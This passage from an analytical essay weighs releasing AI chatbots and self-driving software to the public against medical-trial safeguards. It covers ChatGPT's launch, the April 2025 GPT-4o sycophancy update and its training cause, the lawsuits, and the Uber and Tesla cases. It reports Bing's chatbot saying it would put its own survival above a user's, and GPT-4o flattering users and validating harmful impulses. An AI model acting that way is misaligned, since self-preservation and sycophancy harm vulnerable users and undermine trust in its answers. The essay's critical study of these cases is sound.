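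Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis then ran seven studies in several Western countries and found the aversion only in the one that exactly repeated an earlier study (Aarhus University, *Researchers dismantle research bomb*). They concluded that it does not generalise. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) objected that the other six studies had changed many things at once, including the tense of the stories and the number of questions, so nobody could tell which change had mattered. The exchange of letters in PNAS continued into 2024.

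People's choices may be more informative than their stated approval. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans about a real programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. Only 39 percent of those asked which option was most morally appropriate picked a randomised test. Among 500 other people whose votes could decide how the programme treated 200 real households, 72 percent chose the test, as did 67 percent of 75 policy experts and practitioners. Some voters stood to earn money from what the test revealed, and all of them were choosing for other people. The result shows that the public will run experiments on strangers, but leaves open how those strangers would feel about it.

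### Secrecy and risk

The evidence supports Meyer's claim that some people object to a randomised test of two policies they would accept separately. That objection is hard to defend, but the anger at Facebook, Koko and Zurich may have had a different cause. Dietvorst and colleagues think the famous controversies arose because the experiments contained something objectionable in itself, such as OkCupid's lies to its customers.

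This is plainly true of the Zurich study, since accounts posing as rape survivors would have been no more acceptable in every discussion on the forum than in some. The Facebook study is harder to judge. Hiding good news from all users would have caused an outcry, but the News Feed was already hiding posts by rules that no user had seen or approved. Meyer's argument fits Koko's crisis study best. Platforms that give every young person in distress only a hotline number are also following an untested policy, and Morris complained that they do not check what happens next.

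Fewer than one in five of her participants mentioned consent or notice, so their comments only partly support the view that people mainly object to secrecy. But her stories differ from the online cases because a patient can see a poster on a wall and ask about it, while a Facebook user could not see that a friend's post was missing and a Reddit user could not tell that a sympathetic stranger was a program.

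*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that platforms do not ask users to consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them that a test is happening. The public learned of the Facebook and Koko experiments because somebody published them, and Meyer and colleagues warn that an organisation that expects a backlash may test in secret or not test at all. As a partial remedy, the overview suggests running sensitive or deceptive tests on a site the researchers control, where they can ask for consent. If asking beforehand would spoil the result, they can explain everything to participants at the end. Facebook could have sent its 689,003 users such an explanation in January 2012.

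Meyer's argument also applies only when neither version is objectionable and nobody has reason to think one is worse. That describes Pearson's messages better than a new AI system that might give dangerous advice. Even for a system that carries such a risk, the argument does not favour releasing it to everyone. In the example of the chatbot with ten million users, trying an update on 100,000 of them exposes far fewer people to an unknown danger than giving it to all of them at once. If the firm needed consent only for the small test, it would have a reason to skip the test. Meyer and colleagues accept that people may reasonably insist on consenting before anyone imposes an untested policy on them, and that applies to the ten million as much as to the 100,000.

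## ChatGPT, from "research preview" to the GPT-4o update

The chatbot firm in the earlier examples is invented, but OpenAI has done most of what that firm does. The company opened ChatGPT to the public as a "research preview" on 30 November 2022 and asked people to report its faults. Nine weeks later, OpenAI was selling subscriptions. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them too readily. It withdrew the update within days. Plaintiffs in more than thirty lawsuits now blame ChatGPT for suicides and other harm.

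### The launch

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it was introducing ChatGPT "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses". It asked people to flag bad answers on the site, and particularly wanted to hear about harmful answers that came up in ordinary use and anything that would help it "uncover and understand novel risks". Adults could enter a feedback contest to win up to $500 in credit for OpenAI's services. Few sellers say they are releasing a product to learn from their customers, but OpenAI did, and it asked the public to help find risks it did not yet know about.

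OpenAI was frank about the faults it knew of. It warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong or made no sense, that rewording a question could change the answer, and that the chatbot usually guessed what an unclear question meant instead of asking. It also warned that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias. These warnings all concerned the quality of particular answers and did not cover how months of conversation might affect a user, an understandable omission for a product that the public had not yet used.

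OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also played the product down. At launch he called it an "early demo of what's possible", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. In a December tweet quoted by Fast Company Middle East, he warned that the chatbot had severe limits and that what it did well could give people "a misleading impression of greatness". That impression is an obstacle to informed consent, because someone who reads a list of limitations and then gets a fluent, correct answer has some reason to discount the list.

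Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT's launch to be a large test. According to a press account that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2023), some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it reached a million users within five days. Many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise ChatGPT had launched. The phrase "low-key research preview" became an office joke, and staff put it on laptop stickers. OpenAI set no limit on how many people could join, whereas the sponsor of a device trial decides in advance how many subjects it needs.

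OpenAI announced a "pilot subscription plan" at $20 a month in *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023), published on 1 February. Subscribers got access at busy times, faster replies and priority on new features. The free version continued, and OpenAI said subscriptions would help support it. Bloomberg reported that the company had just signed a deal with Microsoft, said to be worth $10 billion, and was looking for a way to cover its high running costs and make a profit.

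A sponsor testing a medical device may recover its costs during the trial, so the fee alone would not prove that OpenAI had moved from testing to selling. But the company was already considering cheaper plans and plans for businesses, which is hard to describe as anything but commercialization. Two months later it gave paying subscribers early access to GPT-4, its newest and least familiar model, and hoped to extend it to more people over time.

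### OpenAI's case for early release

One of OpenAI's two arguments for its policy of iterative deployment is that laboratory work cannot reveal everything. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company said that it tested new systems rigorously, and had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, but could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse them. It had begun giving developers and researchers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and about two years later it wrote that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most".

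The other reason is that society copes better with gradual change. In its post on planning for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, OpenAI argued that releasing steadily stronger systems gives people time to see the benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and write regulations "while the stakes are relatively low". It wanted to avoid the world having only one chance to get a powerful system right.

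The company had taken a different approach in 2019, when it initially withheld an earlier model, GPT-2, because it feared malicious use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the change. If powerful AI arrives in one sudden leap, developers should practice for it by treating today's systems with great caution. If it arrives in many small steps, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

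OpenAI is right that laboratory testing has limits, and the FDA's rules for device trials start from the same fact. Bench and animal tests cannot show everything an implant will do in a patient, so it eventually has to be tried on people, and the law sets conditions for doing so. OpenAI's premise therefore justifies testing on people, but it does not explain why the test should be open to anyone who signs up, with no outside review. OpenAI partly accepts this when it says that it releases systems to "a steadily broadening group of people". GPT-3 roughly fits that description, since developers and researchers got it first, but ChatGPT went from the laboratory to a million people in five days.

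Medical research offers no ready answer to the argument that public release helps society adapt. A trial with 300 volunteers would have taught legislators, teachers and employers almost nothing about living with chatbots, and they probably did learn faster because ChatGPT was widely available. But people can adapt only to problems they notice. A student who submits a reference the chatbot invented soon finds out, while someone whose chatbot agrees with everything may think it gives good advice.

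OpenAI qualified its argument. It said that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift, in which case it would significantly change its plans, and that developers like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. If the auditor could also delay the release, such an audit would perform some of the functions of an institutional review board (IRB).

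### "We are the test subjects"

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, and within two weeks more than a million people in 169 countries had access. In long conversations the chatbot sometimes became menacing. It told one user that if it had to choose between that person's survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. In response, Microsoft limited conversations to six questions, but it also added the chatbot to Skype and its mobile apps.

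In *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies’ Guinea Pigs*, the Wall Street Journal columnist Mims (2023) wrote that the companies were running a massive experiment "and we are the test subjects". He quoted Altman, who had said that it was critical to show the world these tools early, "while still somewhat broken". Mims also pointed out that the testing was commercially useful because it gave the companies huge amounts of data on how people use chatbots. Competitors could only imitate this by paying for data that the researcher Nathan Lambert considered much worse. Lambert worked for one of those competitors, but he did not want the experiment stopped. He expected many harms and thought it better that people knew they were coming.

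Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the releases to putting a possible carcinogen in the drinking water and waiting to see what happens. Her research suggests that people form lasting opinions during a short period when a subject is new to them, so if a chatbot misinforms them then, a later correction may not undo the damage. The comparison overstates the danger, since nobody had shown that wrong answers from ChatGPT were comparably harmful. It is more persuasive about reversibility, because a company cannot take back what a chatbot has already told people, even if it replaces the chatbot overnight.

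The psychologist Geoffrey Miller made a more legal version of the complaint in March 2023, in a comment on Lizka's Effective Altruism Forum post about the launch of GPT-4. He said that he would need an IRB's approval to run a behavioural experiment on as few as ten people, while OpenAI was collecting detailed personal data from over 100 million with no such review. He thought an honest consent form would tell users that their data might help build systems that could make their jobs obsolete or even threaten humanity.

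Miller suggested that OpenAI might be breaking the Common Rule if it had ever received federal research money, but this is doubtful because an old grant for other work would not bring ChatGPT under the rule. His claim that the company sought generalizable knowledge is stronger. He counted the model's own parameters as such knowledge, which goes beyond the usual meaning of the term, but OpenAI also publishes general lessons about how people use and misuse AI.

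### The update of April 2025

Between GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 and the following spring, OpenAI released several major updates aimed at improving its personality and helpfulness. It began rolling out another on 24 April 2025. The following week, it described what went wrong in a short post, then in a fuller one on 2 May.

#### What changed in training

To make such a model, OpenAI first trains a base model on a large body of text and then tunes it on examples of ideal answers. Next, it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, several "reward signals" score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

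For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes, including better use of feedback, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

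OpenAI gave no weights in either post, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the older signals and 0.5 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings count for a fifth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.82 to 0.74. If they count for two fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.74. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although neither answer has become better or worse.

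OpenAI's short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the error to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its fuller post, OpenAI said the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. It acknowledged that this raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

#### What the tests showed

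Before a release, OpenAI runs "offline" evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions to test the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The results generally looked good. OpenAI also runs safety evaluations that can block a release. At the time these dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions on subjects such as suicide and health. It had no evaluation for sycophancy at this stage, even though staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and its researchers were studying emotional reliance.

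Experienced staff then talked to the model in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users, comparing ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI had just trained it partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so good ratings in the test were weak evidence of anything beyond users' approval. The test could confirm that people enjoyed the answers, but it would almost certainly miss it if they enjoyed them for a bad reason.

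The update had good test results, but a few testers had misgivings. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Under medical device law, a preference test is exempt from the trial rules only if it puts nobody at risk. OpenAI gave a preference test more weight than its own experts' doubts about how the model behaved.

#### Withdrawal

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched the feedback and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the update for up to five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

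OpenAI responded well within the five working days that a device sponsor has to stop a dangerous study. Unlike a sponsor, though, it did not need outside approval before trying again. It published its account voluntarily and gave no estimate of how many people had acted on the model's encouragement. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and so had not announced the update beforehand, which left users with no particular reason to be on their guard.

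The episode gives only limited support to the case for iterative deployment. Public use exposed within days a fault that OpenAI's measurements had missed, but the company could have found it in the laboratory if it had looked. The experts had sensed something before the release, and a sycophancy test was possible, since OpenAI set about adding one afterwards. OpenAI also said that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" far more than they had a year earlier. It could learn that only by watching how people used ChatGPT, and their growing reliance is a reason to be more careful with each later update.

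#### The promised alpha phase

OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or a tester's judgment. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. "In some cases", it planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which users who wanted to give direct feedback would try a model before launch.

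Of these promises, the alpha phase comes closest to the protections in a trial, because participants would know that the model was unfinished and would have chosen to try it. In its fuller post, OpenAI did not mention telling the users in its A/B test or asking for their consent. But alpha volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, while a flattering model probably most needs testing on lonely or suicidal people, whom no careful firm would want to recruit. Trials of medicines face the same difficulty, though an IRB can require extra safeguards for vulnerable subjects. If a firm runs an alpha phase alone, nobody outside it can insist on those safeguards.

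### The lawsuits

Most of what follows is allegation. The families' lawyers are the source for many of the details, and the rulings described here concern procedure.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had died by suicide on 11 April. It was the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, according to Edelson PC (2026), which represents the Raines with the non-profit Tech Justice Law Project. The parents allege that over months of conversation GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), Tech Justice Law Project also accuses the chatbot of helping him plan his death.

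The suit brings claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines say that OpenAI used technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a post on the safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. It said its top priority was making sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse".

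Adam Raine died two weeks before the April update, so his parents' case is about GPT-4o as it was beforehand. OpenAI dealt with the update's sycophancy by going back to an earlier version, whose responses it described as more balanced. If the Raines are right, the earlier versions were dangerous too, and the problem only became obvious to everybody during the five days in April.

#### The allegations about testing

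Seven more suits followed in California that November, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. Their lawyers say that OpenAI sold ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and failed to warn people about it. They object that it remembers intimate details, imitates human empathy and echoes users' emotions, and argue that it can feed paranoia and delusions by failing to challenge false beliefs.

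Tech Justice Law Project accuses OpenAI of a business strategy of releasing powerful products to the public "and learning from what happens", wording that could almost come from OpenAI's own posts. The two sides broadly agree that OpenAI learns from releases, but disagree about whether it had done enough before them.

OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update gives the plaintiffs some help, because the company admitted that staff had discussed sycophancy for some time and that it had no specific pre-release test for it. But that admission is weak evidence of what anyone warned of before GPT-4o's launch a year earlier. OpenAI also said it tested answers about suicide and health, which counts against any suggestion that it did no relevant testing. Expert witnesses would have to address whether those tests could have caught a problem that developed over months of conversation. Even a finding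 that OpenAI tested too little would not establish that the chatbot caused a particular death.

#### OpenAI's defence and the state of the cases

OpenAI has argued in court that ChatGPT is a service and that product liability law therefore does not apply to it. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, whereas someone who sues over a service generally has to prove carelessness. The families reply that the defects come from deliberate design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety. If OpenAI wins this point, the negligence claims could still go forward, and how much testing it did before release would matter even more.

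In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy combined *Raine* with eleven other suits for joint management, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). He paused the cases until one judge could be assigned to them all, and made no finding about ChatGPT. By a hearing in late July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Swift thought the litigation could last for years. On 1 December Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

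One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. Mathias died a year after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update, so the litigation now extends beyond the GPT-4o of 2024 and 2025.

In a separate federal suit, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, blames ChatGPT for his suicide. A state case concerns his mother's death. Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the estate's suit in favour of the state proceedings. He was deciding which court should hear the dispute and did not rule on the chatbot's role.

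Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The attorneys general also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one model to the next with insufficient safety testing, and they describe sycophancy as a way to manipulate users and keep them coming back. Iowa has added a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

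Lawsuits like these can compensate families and make firms more careful. But they come after the harm, and a plaintiff has to know enough about what happened to bring one. An IRB would have asked before the release what OpenAI planned to do if a user became suicidal.

### Open and closed previews

A firm can call a release a "preview" whether it is open to everyone or to a few chosen partners. ChatGPT in 2022 was open to almost anyone with an account. Microsoft and OpenAI regarded the new Bing as a test on a limited portion of the public, and Mims called it a sort of invite-only beta. After two weeks, however, more than a million people had been let in. At that scale, requiring an invitation does little to protect anyone. It slows user growth, which helps if the firm is watching closely, but it does not select people who understand the risks.

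OpenAI said in its statement on safety and alignment that it might release riskier future systems much more narrowly, by deploying them only in constrained environments, limiting them to "trusted users", or releasing tools the AI had developed without releasing the AI itself. A release to trusted users resembles a device trial in that the company chooses who may use the product. An AI firm can then train those users, monitor what they do and cut off their access.

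The restrictions serve different purposes, though. The device rules exist mainly to protect patients from the product. OpenAI raised the idea of trusted users while discussing models whose risks might become unacceptable, and one of its main concerns is malicious misuse. Limiting access reduces that danger but does little to protect the people on whom a partner uses the model. A company in a closed preview can deploy the system to its own staff or customers, who may never learn that it is a preview.

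## Self-driving software on public roads

A car owner can choose to try unfinished driving software, but the pedestrians it could kill have no say. California already applies something like medicine's line between research and treatment to self-driving cars, requiring one permit to test them on public roads and another to put them into ordinary service.

### California's permits

California's legislature passed a law on autonomous vehicles in 2012 and left the details to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which overhauled its rules in April 2026. Manufacturers now test with a safety driver at the wheel, then without one, before they can apply to run a commercial service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

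The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines testing partly by its purpose, much as the FDA does. Testing means that the manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees operate the vehicle on public roads to assess, demonstrate and validate what the driving system can do. Before the first trip, the manufacturer must try the vehicle under controlled conditions that resemble the roads it will use, and prove that it could pay $5 million in damages. It must also describe its safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk.

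Test drivers need three years with a valid licence, no more than one violation point, no at-fault crash that injured anyone, and no conviction for drunk or drugged driving in the past ten years. The manufacturer must teach them the system's limits and give them practice in recovering from hazardous situations.

The manufacturer of an ordinary car must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a driver before it can test without one. It must notify local authorities in writing of the roads, dates and hours of testing and the number of vehicles. Its staff must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.

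The third stage is deployment, which California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as any operation on public roads outside a testing programme. The DMV approves deployment if the manufacturer's testing convinces the department that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The rules never define that phrase, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech points out, so the department has wide discretion.

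| | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier testing (ordinary cars) | Controlled conditions | 50,000 miles with a driver | 50,000 miles under a testing permit |
| Who supervises | The manufacturer's trained test driver | Remote staff | Remote staff, or the customer if the system needs one |
| Fares | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed, with a separate state permit |
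| Regular failure reports | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Length of permit | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable | Until the DMV withdraws it or the firm gives it up |

At every stage the manufacturer must send the DMV the full crash reports it is required to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The car must store its sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision, and the manufacturer must keep the data for three years. The DMV can cut the size of a fleet, restrict its hours, or require a driver in the car again. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can suspend a permit at once.

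In California, members of the public may ride in a test vehicle, but only for free. This is stricter than the rule for medical devices, which lets a sponsor recover its costs. The state DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the rules govern tests of the vehicle, not of a particular use for it, so a ban on payment fits the goal of testing safety. A company may not use the testing period to find out whether a taxi business would be profitable.

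Passenger services also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements the 2026 rules did not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Under CPUC (2026), deployed services may charge passengers but pilot services may not. In August 2026 the commission approved an application from Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States. The approval allows Waymo to charge for driverless rides in 18 counties, according to Electrek (2026).

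The permit system lacks some of the protections of a medical trial. No ethics committee reviews the testing, and the notice that the DMV requires for passengers in driverless tests covers their personal data but not the danger. A manufacturer must apply again before it raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour or enters a new area, but a new version of the driving software is not on the list of changes that require an application. Still, the permits provide most of the protections that a chatbot release lacks, including an outside body that reviews the evidence beforehand and can stop the test.

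### Uber in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, with an employee at the wheel but no testing permit. The California DMV ordered it to stop the same day, according to Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Its chief counsel, Brian Soublet, threatened legal action in a letter quoted in ITPro's *Uber's self-driving trial hits red light in San Francisco* (2016). The permit cost $150, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration*, so the price cannot explain why Uber refused to get one.

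Uber said its cars did not meet California's definition of autonomous vehicles because they still needed an operator in the driver's seat (KQED's *Uber to State*). It also complained that the state was applying the law unevenly, because Tesla's optional Autopilot matched the abilities of Uber's fleet (MacRumors' *Uber Pulls Self-Driving Cars From San Francisco*, 2016).

The current rules explicitly treat a car as a test vehicle even when a person monitors it and stands ready to take over. Safety drivers are there because nobody yet trusts the software, so if their presence exempted the car from the rules, no company would need a permit for the riskiest stage of testing.

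Uber's complaint about Tesla was stronger. Both companies' software steered and braked on public roads while a person watched, so Uber could fairly ask why its trained employees needed the state's permission when Tesla's customers did not. The DMV distinguished the two by the software's purpose. Uber was building a car that would eventually drive itself, while Tesla was then selling help with steering and speed, mostly for highways. Tesla's later software made that distinction much harder to maintain.

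On 21 December the DMV moved to revoke the registrations of Uber's 16 cars because the company had not properly marked them as test vehicles (Thanawala, 2016, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*). Uber sent the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them and the state required no comparable permit. A few months later the company applied for a California permit and got one.

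### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, from an unknown object to a vehicle to a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path with each change. Uber had not designed the system to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied on the operator to step in.

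The board named the operator's looking at a phone as the probable cause of the crash, and also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had earlier found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

A California permit might not have saved her, since California also allows testing with a single safety driver, and a trained driver can look at a phone. But California already required permit holders to report interventions by the driver, so its regulator would have received figures that Arizona never asked for. The New York Times reported soon after the crash that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions.

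Uber's passengers had at least chosen to get into a self-driving car, and its operator was doing a paid job, but Herzberg had not agreed to take part in the testing.

### Tesla's beta

In October 2020 Tesla began sending a few car owners a "beta" of software called Full Self-Driving, which steers, changes lanes, turns at junctions and obeys traffic lights on ordinary streets while the owner watches. At first Tesla chose the drivers, and later it gave access to owners whom its software had scored as careful. By the end of 2022 anyone in the United States or Canada who had bought the Full Self-Driving package could use the beta. In January 2023, when the package cost as much as $15,000, Tesla put the number of these buyers at about 400,000.

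These drivers needed no permit because Tesla classed its beta as Level 2 and California's permits start at Level 3. The levels come from a 0-to-5 scale used by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2 the software steers and controls the speed, but the person must supervise constantly. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions and alerts the person to take over when necessary, and at Levels 4 and 5 it needs no such help. California's definition of an autonomous vehicle, reproduced in a bill on LegiScan, excludes driver assistance that cannot drive the car without "the active control or monitoring of a human operator".

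The state requires Uber to have training records, insurance and a permit when its employee supervises unfinished software on a city street, but a Tesla customer can do much the same with only an ordinary driving licence. Software that is too unreliable to drive alone therefore gets less scrutiny than software that nearly can, although the less reliable software depends more on the person at the wheel.

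Tesla warned drivers in the release notes that the beta might "do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them to keep their hands on the wheel. Someone who read that and switched the software on knew more about the risks than most people who try an AI preview. But Tesla had also sold the software as Full Self-Driving, a name that implies the car can drive without supervision.

In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars that had Full Self-Driving Beta or were due to receive it. NHTSA had found that the software could drive straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane, roll through stop signs, enter intersections on a yellow light without due caution and respond poorly to changes in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but fixed the cars with a software update. It said it knew of no deaths or injuries linked to the faults. The sponsor of an experimental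 medical device would have had to show the FDA its plan for finding such faults before testing the device on people.

In the spring of 2024, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving Beta to Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The new name describes the driver's duty more accurately, but it no longer indicates that the software is unfinished.

### California's case over the name

In November 2023 the California DMV acted under the state's advertising rules and filed accusations against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars, according to the agency's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The DMV objected to the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement on Tesla's website that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

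An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and found the terms misleading. The judge wrote that Tesla's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026), and proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. In December the DMV adopted the findings but permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days.

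After more than four years of misleading advertising, Tesla complied by changing its wording. It stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the DMV closed the matter in February 2026 without a suspension, as California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports.

Car regulation also differs from the FDA's approach to the peptide sellers, whose claims determined which rules applied to the product. In California, the DMV brought a case against Tesla's advertising over claims that its cars could drive themselves, but those claims did not make the cars autonomous under the state's rules. The case depended on the finding that the cars "cannot now" operate as autonomous vehicles, which also kept them out of the permit system.

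The 2026 rules might have offered another way to cover Tesla's cars. They describe an autonomous vehicle partly as one capable of driving at Level 3 or above or "designed with the goal" of doing so, and Tesla has said for years that its goal is a car that needs no supervision. But the rules still limit testing to the manufacturer's own staff and designees, and California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) describes a test vehicle as one that the manufacturer alone operates. A customer's car is hard to fit into that description, so Tesla stayed outside the testing rules by having the public drive.

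Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area depends on a similar distinction. The company calls it "Robotaxi", but a human sits in the driver's seat, and Tesla runs it on the type of charter permit that limousine firms hold. According to Electrek, an official of the utilities commission said in March 2026 that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service", so it does not have to file the quarterly safety data that Waymo must.

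### Federal investigations in 2026

Federal law does not require carmakers to get approval before selling a car. They certify that the car meets the safety standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards if something seems wrong. In October 2024 it began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian.

A year later it opened a second investigation, of 2.88 million cars. According to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua report reprinted by Sina, the agency was examining 58 reports of cars that broke traffic laws with Full Self-Driving on, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light. If the agency finds an unreasonable safety risk, it can seek a recall.

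The inquiries have since spread to driverless cars. Tesla began a commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified the car (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). It wants to know how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some safety standards did not apply. In October, the agency began to consider a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed through active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes, and the evidence so far is three links to videos.

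Crashes have continued. In June 2026 a Model 3 ran into a house in Harris County, Texas, and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that an automated driving system was on, and NHTSA opened an inquiry, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). In another crash, a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 in New Jersey and killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla told the regulator driver assistance was engaged, but much else in the public record is redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same redactions in three further reports that November.

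A report that a system was "engaged" does not establish that it was driving at the moment of the crash or that it caused the crash. The federal reporting order covers any crash in which the system was on at some point in the preceding 30 seconds, so the driver may already have taken over. Even a system that was still on may not have been the cause. The details that could settle these questions are blacked out.

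### Is supervised driving safer?

Tesla answers its critics with figures it published in late 2025. They show that cars in North America with Full Self-Driving engaged travelled about five million miles per major collision, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. If supervised software really prevents six crashes in seven, restricting it would lead to more deaths, including among pedestrians.

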